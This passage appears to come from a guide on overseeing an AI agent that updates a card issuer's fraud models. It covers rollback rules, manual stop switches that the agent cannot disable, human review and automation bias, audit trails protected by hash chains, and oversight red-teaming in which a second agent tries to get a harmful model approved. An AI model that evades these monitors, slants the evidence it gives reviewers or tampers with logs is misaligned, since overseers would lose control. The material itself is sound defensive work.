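A firm can keep using the combined score to judge whether a change is worthwhile, and add a few separate limits, or guardrails, for the groups the change is most likely to harm. As with drift tests, dividing the significance level by the number of guardrails controls false alarms but makes small harms harder to detect. AgentX applies one such limit when an experiment runs on both of Kuaishou's apps. A guardrail violation on either app blocks approval, however well the other performs.

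### When to go back

A firm should decide what will trigger a rollback before it releases the model, because engineers who have just launched a model are inclined to explain away bad results. Some triggers can use fast measures, such as crashes, response times, malformed data and the number of blocks, but others have to wait for chargebacks. AgentX similarly separates fast and slow measures in its live tests, using real-time figures only to check the system's health and daily figures to judge whether a change worked.

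The fast triggers should compare the new model with the old one on the same payments. A trigger based on the number of blocks alone would misfire during an attack, as a fixed ceiling on blocks would.

A rollback trigger that compares performance only with recent results can also miss faults. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), researchers inserted three faulty software modules into each of four runs of a robot system. One policy released every module and restored the old version if performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It caught all the faults in three runs but none in the fourth, where performance never fell far enough below that median. Testing the modules before release stopped all twelve. Rollback is therefore a poor substitute for testing before release, and its trigger should use a baseline that the new model's results cannot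 gradually lower.

A new model that has learned to recognise a new scam will disagree with the old model precisely where the old one is wrong, so disagreement alone does not show that the new model is at fault. While labels are missing, Sadeghian and colleagues therefore compare the two models' predictions but end a canary only when three signs appear together: the new model gives the same answer to every case, the old model still gives varied answers, and the two often disagree. The card issuer should immediately roll back a model that suddenly blocks nothing or everything. If the models often disagree but the new one still gives varied answers, the issuer should pause the release and have a person review it.

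### What has to go back together

*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a decision system's behaviour as a function of its code, data, feature definitions, model, prompts and computing environment, and notes that reproducing past behaviour requires fixing the versions of all of them.

Thresholds are the simplest example. Suppose the issuer's old model blocks 5,000 payments a day at a threshold of 0.90. The new model generally gives lower scores, so it blocks the same number at 0.80. If engineers restore the old model but leave the threshold at 0.80, it may block several times as many payments as before. The same problem can occur if they don't restore the old calibration, the step that converts a model's raw scores into probabilities.

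A rollback can also leave a model mismatched with its features, the inputs computed from raw data. *Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization* (2026) examines a shopping recommender that reads a numerical summary of each customer's long-term history. Both the ranking model and the summaries usually update daily. After a rollback of 10 days, the old ranking model would read summaries 10 days newer than any it had trained on. The summaries cover 305 days, so if customers shop at a steady rate, 10 days' worth of items enter and 10 days' worth leave, a turnover of about 6.6%. The mismatch is small in this case because the summaries change slowly. A fraud model that counts a card's payments in the last hour could be much more sensitive to a change in how the system calculates that count.

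Engineers can design some changes to be easy to reverse. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes a system that phases a feature in or out gradually, within limits on scope and speed. The system can automatically pause or reverse the change when a safety measure crosses its threshold, and reversing it requires no retraining. Blue-green deployment keeps two identical production environments. One handles live traffic while engineers prepare the other, so they can go back by switching traffic (*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning*, 2026). Switching back restores the whole software environment, but not a database that both environments share.

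### Switching back and forth, and stale fallbacks

A rollback can start a cycle of retraining and further rollbacks. Suppose a faulty data feed spoils a newly trained model, and the software restores the old one. The old model also performs badly because the feed is still faulty, which triggers another retraining, another bad model and another rollback. Meanwhile, customers get different answers from one day to the next.

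Sadeghian and colleagues break the cycle with a waiting period that depends on the cause of the failure. After corrupted data, the system may not retrain until 200 consecutive cases have been clean or a long time limit has passed. After an ordinary quality failure, the wait is shorter and can end early if performance drops severely, enough labels are available and the data are clean. In a follow-up test designed after they had seen earlier results, this approach let the system resume updating, while a single fixed wait did not. But in their main test of corrupted data, the system rolled back and still did worse than policies that simply retrained. The evidence for separate waiting periods is therefore limited, though it takes little effort to find out why a model failed before training another.

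The opposite risk is that the fallback version has become too old. In the earlier retraining example, the number of frauds a model missed daily rose by one for each day it aged. A version that missed 200 frauds a day when new would miss about 260 a day after 60 days. Rolling back to it from the candidate that misses 240 would increase missed fraud.

When the agent's recent models are suspect, the issuer can send all traffic to the scripted model that serves its holdout group, provided that model passes the same tests as any other candidate. The scripted model stays current because it retrains on schedule without the agent. The issuer also needs a short list of fixed rules, such as blocking cards reported stolen, for when a broken data feed means no model can be trusted. Alenezi also recommends simpler models or fixed rules as a fallback.

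### A rollback policy for the card issuer

The figures are again illustrative.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Automatic rollback | The new model crashes, gives every payment the same answer, or takes more than twice the normal time for five minutes; or, over an hour, its number of blocks differs by more than 20% from the old model's on the same payments |
| Immediate alert to the duty manager | A sharp rise in malformed data or complaint calls; or, over a week of 15-day-old payments, 20% more missed fraud than at the same age before the release |
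| Decision after 30 days | The head of fraud risk reviews the combined cost of missed fraud and wrongful refusals |
| Who may order a rollback | The duty manager, alone and at any hour; the agent may stop its own changes and request a rollback |
| Version to restore | In the first week, the previous version; after that, the scripted model unless the cause is known |
| What returns with it | Feature definitions, thresholds, calibration, code, and the settings that direct traffic |
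| How long versions stay available | The previous version runs in the background until its successor has been live for a week; every released version stays in storage for 180 days |
| After a rollback | No new release until a named person has recorded the cause; two rollbacks in 30 days suspend the agent's approval |

During a canary release, the candidate model handles 1% of payments and blocks only about two an hour, far too few for the hourly comparison to work. It should therefore also score the other 99% in the background.

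When missed fraud rises, the system alerts a person instead of starting a rollback, because fraud may have increased everywhere. The choice of which version to restore depends on when the fault entered. If the agent releases a model every week, a fault that chargebacks confirm after a month may have entered four releases ago. If the later models inherited it, restoring last week's model would not remove it.

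The agent cannot order the rollback itself, because restoring an older model does not count as giving up autonomy.

### Harms that remain

Restoring the previous model affects only future decisions. If the stricter fraud model from the earlier example ran for a day, it would block 4,950 more good payments than the current one. Some of those customers might miss a flight or a rent payment, and a rollback the next morning would not help them. A shop that overcharged 10,000 customers by $3 each would still hold $30,000 of their money after it restored the old prices, and its competitors might have raised their prices in response.

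*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying irreversible effects before a candidate goes live and applying stricter controls to them. If a change has written to outside systems, recovery may require compensating transactions, such as refunds. The issuer should record which model version made each decision, so that it can list the affected customers within a day and contact them. It should also quarantine the incident's records until someone has reviewed them.

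A new model needs a smaller canary release and a longer shadow run when its errors could cause irreparable harm. A recommender that might show someone a dull video for a day needs less caution than a system that could leave a traveller abroad without money.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release led the US stockbroker Knight Capital to lose more than $460 million on trades it made in about 45 minutes. No machine learning or AI agent was involved. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

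Knight had changed its order router, which sends customers' orders to the market, for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that day. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, but did not retest the function.

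Engineers installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No one else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should have. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades.

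Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse, because incoming orders still carried the flag and those servers began running Power Peg as well.

The attempted rollback failed because Knight restored the old code while incoming orders still carried the flag that activated Power Peg, a function in that code that had been harmless while inactive. The SEC's order does not record whether Knight had ever practised removing the new code. Sending one flagged test order to a server with the old code would probably have exposed the danger.

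The staged installation did not help either, probably because no flagged orders arrived until the programme opened. A staged release reveals a fault only if the new code processes cases that trigger it. The card issuer should therefore deliberately include rare cases, such as refunds and foreign-currency transactions, in a canary.

Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses, and that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market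 access rule.

### Rehearsing a rollback

Even a well-designed rollback can fail. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to AI systems that act in a physical environment. When conditions changed after the upgrade, rollback succeeded in about 80% of attempts. The figure may not apply to fraud models, but the card issuer should measure its own success rate rather than assume the procedure works.

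The organisation should rehearse a rollback before the agent starts work, every three months, and after any change to the data feeds or features. The rehearsal takes place on a full copy of the system, except for a short final test in live use.

1. Release a deliberately faulty model that blocks twice as many payments as normal. Do not tell the duty manager when it will start.
2. Measure the time until the alarm sounds, until someone acts, and until the old version makes every decision. In live use, this fault would refuse about 34 more good payments every ten minutes.
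3. Check every server to confirm that it runs the right version of each component.
4. Send the restored version a stored sample of payments and compare its decisions with the ones it made originally. They should match exactly.
5. Send it the newest kinds of payment, including any that the issuer introduced after the old version left service. This is the check that could have helped Knight.
6. Produce a list of the customers that the faulty model refused.
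7. In a quiet hour, switch 1% of live traffic to the fallback and back again.

Four successful rehearsals a year are weak evidence of reliability. If a rollback failed one time in ten, it would still succeed four times in a row about 66% of the time. The issuer can automate steps 3 to 5 and run them every night on the copy. After 29 successes in a row, it could be about 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in ten. The nightly runs do not test the people involved, so the quarterly rehearsal is still necessary.

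### A manual stop

The last safeguard is a stop that people can use before they know what has gone wrong. In a fraud system, the stop has to lead to a state that people have chosen and tested beforehand, because simply turning the system off would mean either approving or blocking every payment. If the issuer approved them all, it would let through another 800 frauds a day and lose $120,000, at $150 each, while blocking them all would refuse nearly a million good payments.

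The issuer needs two switches. The first freezes updates and leaves the production model running, for cases where the agent is behaving strangely but customers seem unaffected. The second also moves all decisions to the fallback, or to the fixed rules if the data feed has failed.

Ending the agent's process is not enough to freeze updates, because a training job or scheduled release that it has already started may continue. The first switch should cancel queued jobs, revoke the agent's credentials and make the deployment software refuse any change from the agent's account. It should also stop any other agent or script working on the agent's behalf.

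Both switches should run on separate infrastructure, under accounts that the agent cannot read or change. They should still work if the agent's platform, the usual login service or the main monitoring system is down. The duty manager should be able to use either switch without a second signature, but restarting the agent should require approval from the head of fraud risk and a written reason.

During each quarterly rehearsal, a tester should log in with the agent's credentials and try to disable the switches, restore the agent's access and release a model after the stop. The issuer should let the agent resume work only after all three attempts have failed.

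## Organising human review that can stop a change

A manual stop limits the damage once a bad change is live. Human review can catch the change before then if reviewers have the time to find the fault and the power to reject the change. If an updating agent proposes 100 changes a week, about the pace of YouTube's experiments, and each takes 30 minutes to review, the firm needs 50 hours of review a week. One engineer with ten hours a week for review would have six minutes for each change.

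### Four arrangements

A firm can approve every change, approve changes in batches, review only the changes that triggers flag, or audit a random sample afterwards. The figures below are for a hypothetical firm that makes 100 changes a week, takes 90 minutes to review a batch of ten, and has triggers that flag one change in ten.

| Arrangement | Hours a week | What reviewers can stop | Main weakness |
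|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every change | 50 | Any change, before release | Reviewers run out of time and attention |
| Approve batches of ten | 15 | A whole batch, before release | Good changes can hide a bad one |
| Review exceptions only | 5 | Flagged changes, before release | Nobody sees what the triggers miss |
| Audit a random ten afterwards | 5 | Later changes, once a fault comes to light | Customers have already felt the effect |

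Requiring approval for every change produces a signature for each one, but the signatures are weak evidence of how well anyone reviewed the changes. If 2 of 100 changes are harmful, a reviewer who approves them all unread will be right 98% of the time, and their log will look much like a careful colleague's.

Batch review suits changes whose effects add up. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues point out that when each part passes its own check but the combined outcome breaks a rule, there may be nobody who can answer for the result. One person should therefore own each batch and judge its combined effect. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes a design that releases updates to a safety-checking system in signed batches, each with the test evidence needed to release it or roll it back. Software agents can prepare the batches, while people control thresholds, escalation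 rules and release approvals. Two demonstrations show that the design runs, but they don't test whether reviewers catch more faults with it. If 2% of changes are harmful, about 18% of batches of ten will contain at least one, so reviewers must be able to remove a single change without rejecting the other nine.

*Reviewing exceptions* saves the most time before release, but it relies on the triggers that call in a reviewer. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) suggests involving a person when an action has a large financial effect, when the model's confidence is low or when a case is unlike earlier ones. In this design, the agent assembles the request that the reviewer reads, including its own confidence level. An overconfident agent would therefore request review too rarely and support its requests with one-sided evidence.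 Ordinary code should calculate the triggers from figures that the agent cannot edit.

*Random audits* can find faults that the review triggers were not designed to catch. Suppose 5 of the 100 changes each week share a fault. If the auditor recognises the fault on seeing it, auditing ten random changes a week has a 42% chance of finding it in the first week and an 88% chance within four weeks. A harmful change that occurs only once has a 90% chance of not being audited.

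*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes giving sampled audits the power to stop work. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from an AI. They must thoroughly understand its design, its behaviour and how they made it, but they need not explain the model's internal workings beyond what the industry knows. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they can show that they understand it. After repeated failures, the team loses its authority to release anything and must roll back the affected releases. The proposal is meant for AI laboratories, and the paper reports no trial. A card issuer could use the same method, for example by asking whoever approved a fraud model to explain why it refuses more payments from travellers.

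An engineer with ten hours a week for review could combine the two arrangements that take the least time, spending five hours on changes that a trigger flagged and five on a random sample of the rest. The sample would show whether the triggers miss changes that need review.

### Matching the arrangement to the change

Reviewing a change after release is acceptable only if customers will suffer little harm before the review and the firm can repair that harm. If a change causes the system to wrongly refuse 100 more payments a day, it will have wrongly refused 700 more by the time of a weekly audit.

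| Change | Can the firm undo the harm? | Size of effect | First reliable feedback | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small adjustment to video ranking | Mostly | Tiny for each user | Days | Random audit, plus a quarterly review of the combined effect |
| Routine retraining of a fraud model within approved limits | Partly | Small | 30 days | Exceptions only, plus a monthly batch review |
| New pricing settings within narrow bounds | Mostly, through refunds | Small to moderate | Days for sales, months for competitors' reactions | One batch for each local market, before release |
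| New inputs or a new type of fraud model | Partly | Possibly large | 30 days or more | Approve each change |
| A new model for setting credit limits | Often not | Large for the person affected | Months | Approve each change |
| New tests, limits or agent instructions | Depends on what they later let through | Unknown | May never come | Approve each change |

The card issuer pre-authorises its agent's routine changes because, on the day of release, a reviewer could do little more than repeat the checks that the code has already made. The new model has no confirmed outcomes yet. The agent may make only one routine change a week, so a person could easily approve each one, but the reviewer's time is better spent once a month on the last four changes together, when the first chargebacks from the oldest have arrived.

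### Green's critique of human oversight

All four arrangements assume that reviewers will recognise a bad change when they see one. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) gives reasons to doubt this. It examines 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, others let staff override the algorithm, and others demand "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

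Green argues that most evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect. He also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and shift the blame for mistakes from the officials who adopted them to front-line staff. People sometimes accept wrong advice and sometimes wrongly override good advice. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were, while judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Training and explicit instructions to check did not remove the problem, and explanations sometimes increased people's trust in wrong advice. Green also cites some contrary evidence from an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's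 errors.

He writes about a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a decision about someone, so the evidence does not apply directly to model updates. Someone reviewing an update can take longer and see results from thousands of cases, but has no individual customer's story to alert them to a mistake, and the agent may have written the summary they read.

Green's remedy is easier to apply here. He would require a government agency to publish evidence that its planned oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before adopting an algorithm. He also argues that agencies should repair or drop an algorithm that needs frequent overrides. By the same logic, a firm whose reviewers reject a third of the agent's changes should improve the agent or the tests, rather than treat the rejections as proof that oversight is working.

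### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Some of the largest effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category of cancer risk that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

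Other experiments found smaller effects.

- *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. With false AI findings on the screen, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the affected scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without them. The very experienced readers' figure did not change. Each of these percentages rests on only 30 readings.
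- *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The AI still helped both groups overall.
- *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. Fewer than 10% in either sample showed automation bias, which here meant abandoning their own first answer for incorrect advice.

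A reviewer may also spot a fault and approve the change anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists with misleading AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, the trainees still changed the treatment plan to follow the AI. A firm should therefore check whether its reviewers reject faulty changes, as well as whether they notice the faults.

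The experiment closest to checking an agent's report is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves and planted errors in them. Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, and people with a favourable view of AI missed more errors.

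If this pattern holds for model updates, a reviewer will notice a chart with the wrong date but may miss that the test used payments too recent for chargebacks to have come in. The participants were online workers doing a short task, so a fraud specialist should do better on fraud. But the errors that the participants missed most often are similar to those that can make a bad model look good.

### When output doubles

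*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied code review at a software company after its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code) between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled.

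| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed roughly flat, falling from 91% to 85%. The share that reversed earlier changes declined slightly.

These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they cannot show that review still works, because the merge rate depends on the reviewers' own decisions. Suppose reviewers receive 100 changes, 10 of them flawed, and stop 6 of the flawed ones, so they merge 94%. If they later receive 200 changes, 20 of them flawed, and still stop only 6, they merge 97%. The merge rate rises only slightly, but the number of flawed changes that get through rises from 4 to 14.

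Reversals are better evidence because they depend on what happens after the merge. But engineers can reverse only the faults they notice, and He and colleagues caution that counting reversals misses defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. The measure would be even weaker at the card issuer, which learns of its model's mistakes late or never.

The fall in human review doesn't prove harm either, because the automated reviewers may have caught as many faults as people used to. After the mandate, people also left about 9% more comments on AI-written pull requests than on comparable ones.

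Evidence from open-source software is similarly mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, although pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. All these studies measure how much reviewers did rather than how many faults they caught, and none covers changes to fraud, pricing or recommendation models.

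### Better interfaces, more time and real authority

Defenders of human review can reply that most of these reviewers worked under poor conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a firm has some control over it.

The best-supported improvement is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that experiments have found this reduces over-reliance. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they help when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. Making people answerable for their decisions also has support. In an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996), cited by Bodkin and colleagues, people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias.

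The case for more time is less certain, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who spent longer missed fewer errors once the researchers adjusted for other differences, but they also changed more figures that were already right. More time cannot help a reviewer who lacks the relevant evidence, though six minutes is too little to examine a new fraud model.

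Authority is necessary but insufficient. The judges in Green's examples had full authority to disagree with the algorithm and often used it badly. Reviewers without it, however, can't stop anything. A firm can give them real power in four ways:

- If nobody answers a request, the change does not go ahead.
- Refusing takes one click, while approving takes a written reason. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion let more errors through.
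- No reviewer's pay or promotion depends on how many changes go live.
- When the queue exceeds the reviewers' hours, the agent has to wait.

Reviewers also need to keep their skills. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which using AI impaired developers' understanding of a programming library they were learning. Once or twice a year, the card issuer could have each reviewer build and test a fraud model without the agent.

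### What a reviewer must see

The agent may explain its proposal, but it should not choose all the evidence. For each change, the reviewer should see:

1. The exact difference between the candidate and the production model, including changes to data, thresholds and code.
2. Test results taken directly from the measurement code, with separate figures for each customer group.
3. Thirty payments on which the two models disagree, which the code picks at random. The agent's own examples may all favour its candidate.
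4. The total difference from the last version that a person approved.
5. The number of candidates that the agent tried and dropped before this one.
6. A list of what nobody knows yet, such as chargebacks still to come or a data source that has stopped reporting.
7. The version that would return after a rollback, and the date of its last successful test.
8. The agent's recommendation and reasons, which appear only after the reviewer has recorded a first judgement.

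Keeping a record of each reviewer's first judgement makes it possible to measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* recommends counting the cases in which wrong advice leads a reviewer to reverse a correct initial judgement. If reviewers first refused 15 flawed changes and then approved 3 of them after reading the agent's reasons, those reasons would be doing harm.

### What the law requires

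Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers only high-risk systems, which include credit scoring but not fraud detection. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

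Article 14 does not require a person to approve each new model and, as Bodkin and colleagues observe, it does not clearly specify how much overseers must understand. Frequent updates make the duty to understand the system harder to meet, because overseers who learned the limits of one model may know little about the model that replaced it a week later.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Green warns that a rule against solely automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer,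 although European regulators have said that token review doesn't count as human involvement.

The UK relaxed its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions solely by automated means, provided that they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it.

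These rights concern decisions about individuals, not model updates. If a new model rejects a customer's credit application, the customer can ask a person to reconsider the refusal but cannot demand that the lender restore the old model. Nor has a manager who approves the new model taken part in the thousands of decisions it later makes. The lender should still send the number of contested decisions to the people who review updates, because a sudden rise after a release is evidence not selected by the agent.

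### Measuring review with planted errors

Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of controls for machine learning in live use and found that many proposed designs or prototypes but fewer tested them in realistic conditions. A firm therefore has to test its own reviewers, for example by planting flawed changes among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers stop.

Suppose the firm plants 20 flawed changes and reviewers stop 12. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. If 2 of the agent's 100 weekly changes are harmful, reviewers would miss about 42 harmful changes a year at that rate, though the interval means the number could be anywhere from about 20 to 67. If reviewers stopped 60 of 100 planted changes, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 70%.

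The flaws should vary in difficulty, as they did in Beck and colleagues' experiment. The results might look like this:

| Planted flaw | Planted | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A missing column in the training data | 5 | 5 |
| Many more refusals in one customer group | 5 | 4 |
| A test on payments too recent to have chargebacks | 5 | 2 |
| A small change that breaks the cumulative limit | 5 | 1 |

Five cases are too few to give a precise rate for any one flaw, but this pattern would show the firm where to start. Code should enforce the cumulative limit, and the reviewer's screen should show the age of the test data.

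Reviewers should know that the firm plants flawed changes to test them, but not when. The firm should spread the 20 flawed changes over about ten weeks, because planting them all in one week would put reviewers on alert. Each should come with the kind of confident report that the agent normally writes. The deployment software must refuse to release a planted change even if a reviewer approves it. The firm should also include 20 changes that it knows to be sound, because reviewers who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate.

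If people review only the changes that triggers flag, the planted changes should enter before the triggers, so that they test both the triggers and the reviewers. Suppose the triggers flag 14 of 20 planted changes and reviewers stop 12 of those. The reviewers caught 86% of what they saw, but the triggers missed six of the eight changes that got through. A random audit of 10% of changes would catch only 6% of all flawed changes, even if auditors recognised 60% of the flaws they saw.

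Bodkin and colleagues describe a harsher test, which Chan and colleagues (2026) call oversight red-teaming. It checks whether an organisation's controls would catch an AI system trying to sabotage experiments. The card issuer could run the test safely on a copy of its system by instructing a second agent to get a harmful model approved.

The head of fraud risk should set a minimum catch rate before the first test. If reviewers fall below it, the agent should make fewer changes until they pass again. Halving the number of changes would give the same reviewers twice as long for each one, and a repeat test would show whether the extra time helped.

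## Keeping records and deciding who answers for a change

Even good reviewers will let some harmful changes through. The card issuer then has to find which change caused the harm, repair the damage and decide who answers for it. It needs an audit trail to do this, meaning records that let an outsider reconstruct what changed, what evidence the change was based on and who authorized it.

### What the audit trail should contain

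| Record | What to store |
|---|---|
| Each decision | Time, input values exactly as the model received them, score, threshold, model version and result |
| Training data | Sources, dates, the age and origin of the labels, and a list of records in quarantine with the reasons |
| Code and settings | Versions of the training code, feature definitions and calibration, and the random seed |
| Model | One identifier that stays with the model from first training to retirement |
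| Update policy in force | The list of pre-authorised changes, the pass marks, the agent's instructions and permissions, and the version of the language model behind it |
| Rejected candidates | Every candidate that the agent trained, its scores and why it went no further |
| Test results | Test data, fresh baseline score, pass mark on the day, figures for each customer group, and any missing data |
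| Authority | The item on the list that allowed the change, or the approver's name, first judgement and written reason |
| Release and rollback | Start and end of each stage, the version running on each server, alarms, and who ordered a rollback |
| Agent's explanation | The full text, with a label marking it as the agent's own account |

Nobody can interpret the successful candidates without records of the rejected ones, which firms may be tempted to discard. If the agent tried 50 worthless candidates against a pass mark of two standard deviations, the chance that at least one would pass is 68%. A log that held only the winner would look the same whether the agent had tried one candidate or 50.

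The update policy needs a version history because limits change. Suppose the issuer raises its limit on missed frauds from 210 to 220 at the next renewal. A model that misses 215 would exceed the limit before the renewal but not after it, so an investigator has to know which limit applied on the day of the test.

Records of a million decisions a day, at two kilobytes each, take up about 730 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Privacy needs more thought because the input values are personal data. The issuer should keep them in a separate store with its own access rules and deletion dates, and refer to them by number in the rest of the trail.

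### Tracing one refused payment

On Thursday 3 December 2026, the issuer refuses a customer's $420 payment at a hotel in Lisbon. The customer complains, and an analyst confirms that the payment was genuine. The decision record shows that Model 15 scored the payment 0.93, above the threshold of 0.89.

Model 15 had been live for only four days, but that doesn't make it the cause. The investigator runs the stored input values through each version that the issuer has used since the head of fraud risk approved the agent's list on 1 November:

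| Version | Live from | Score | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 12 | Before 1 November | 0.58 | 0.90 | Approve |
| Model 13 | 8 November | 0.61 | 0.90 | Approve |
| Model 13, new threshold | 15 November | 0.61 | 0.89 | Approve |
| Model 14 | 22 November | 0.92 | 0.89 | Refuse |
| Model 15 | 29 November | 0.93 | 0.89 | Refuse |

The result changed with Model 14, and Model 15 inherited the fault. The new threshold did not affect the result, because Model 14 would also have refused the payment at the old threshold of 0.90. If Model 14 had given a score of 0.895, the refusal would have required both the model change and the threshold change, and an investigator who reversed only one of them would have blamed that one alone.

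The training records show why the jump happened. Portuguese hotels send the issuer about 1,000 payments a day, so Model 14's 60 days of training data should have included 60,000 of them, 300 of which were fraudulent. But a fault at one payment processor had left 54,000 records without a currency code, and the agent quarantined them. All 54,000 payments were legitimate, because the chargeback team had already filled in the missing code on the disputed ones. The remaining 6,000 still included all 300 fraudulent payments, so their fraud rate was 5% instead of 0.5%.

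This is still only a likely explanation. To test it, the investigator repairs the 54,000 records and retrains Model 14 five times with different random seeds. If the payment scores well below 0.89 every time, and above 0.89 when the records are left out, the quarantine caused the refusal.

None of the agent's steps broke a rule. It held back 900 payments a day, far below the limit of 1% of all payments. Model 14 blocked about 60 more good payments a day, which is within the 2% limit on the number of blocks and just within the 5% limit for customers abroad (about 63). The fault was in the quarantine rule, which measured the missing records against all payments and so let the agent remove 90% of a small group.

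Replaying the payments since 22 November gives the issuer a list of about 720 refusals to review. The issuer can contact the affected customers, repair the training data and set a separate quarantine limit for each type of merchant.

### Keeping the trail out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the audit trail can destroy evidence without meaning to deceive anyone. It might merge entries that look like duplicates, or replace a month of old experiment records with a summary to save space. Ordinary software should therefore write the entries on data, tests and releases as it carries out each step, under an account that the agent can't use. The agent can read most of the trail, but it should write only its own explanations.

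A hash chain makes later tampering visible. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a record, and changing even one character of the record produces a completely different code. Each new hash depends on the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ),

where eₙ is the new entry and H is the function that calculates the hash. If someone rewrote the entry for 22 November, the stored hashes would no longer match from that point on. Anyone who could rewrite the whole log could also recalculate every hash, so the issuer should copy the latest one each night to a system that only its internal auditors control.

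A hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged. The deployment software should block a model's release until it receives confirmation that the log entry has been stored. Every night, a script should also compare the versions running on the servers with the release records.

The agent's explanation is useful to an investigator, but it can't replace these records. In the hotel case, the agent might have written that it had removed payments with a missing currency code. That would have been true, but it would not have indicated that hotel guests in Portugal were about to have their cards refused, because the agent had not looked for that effect.

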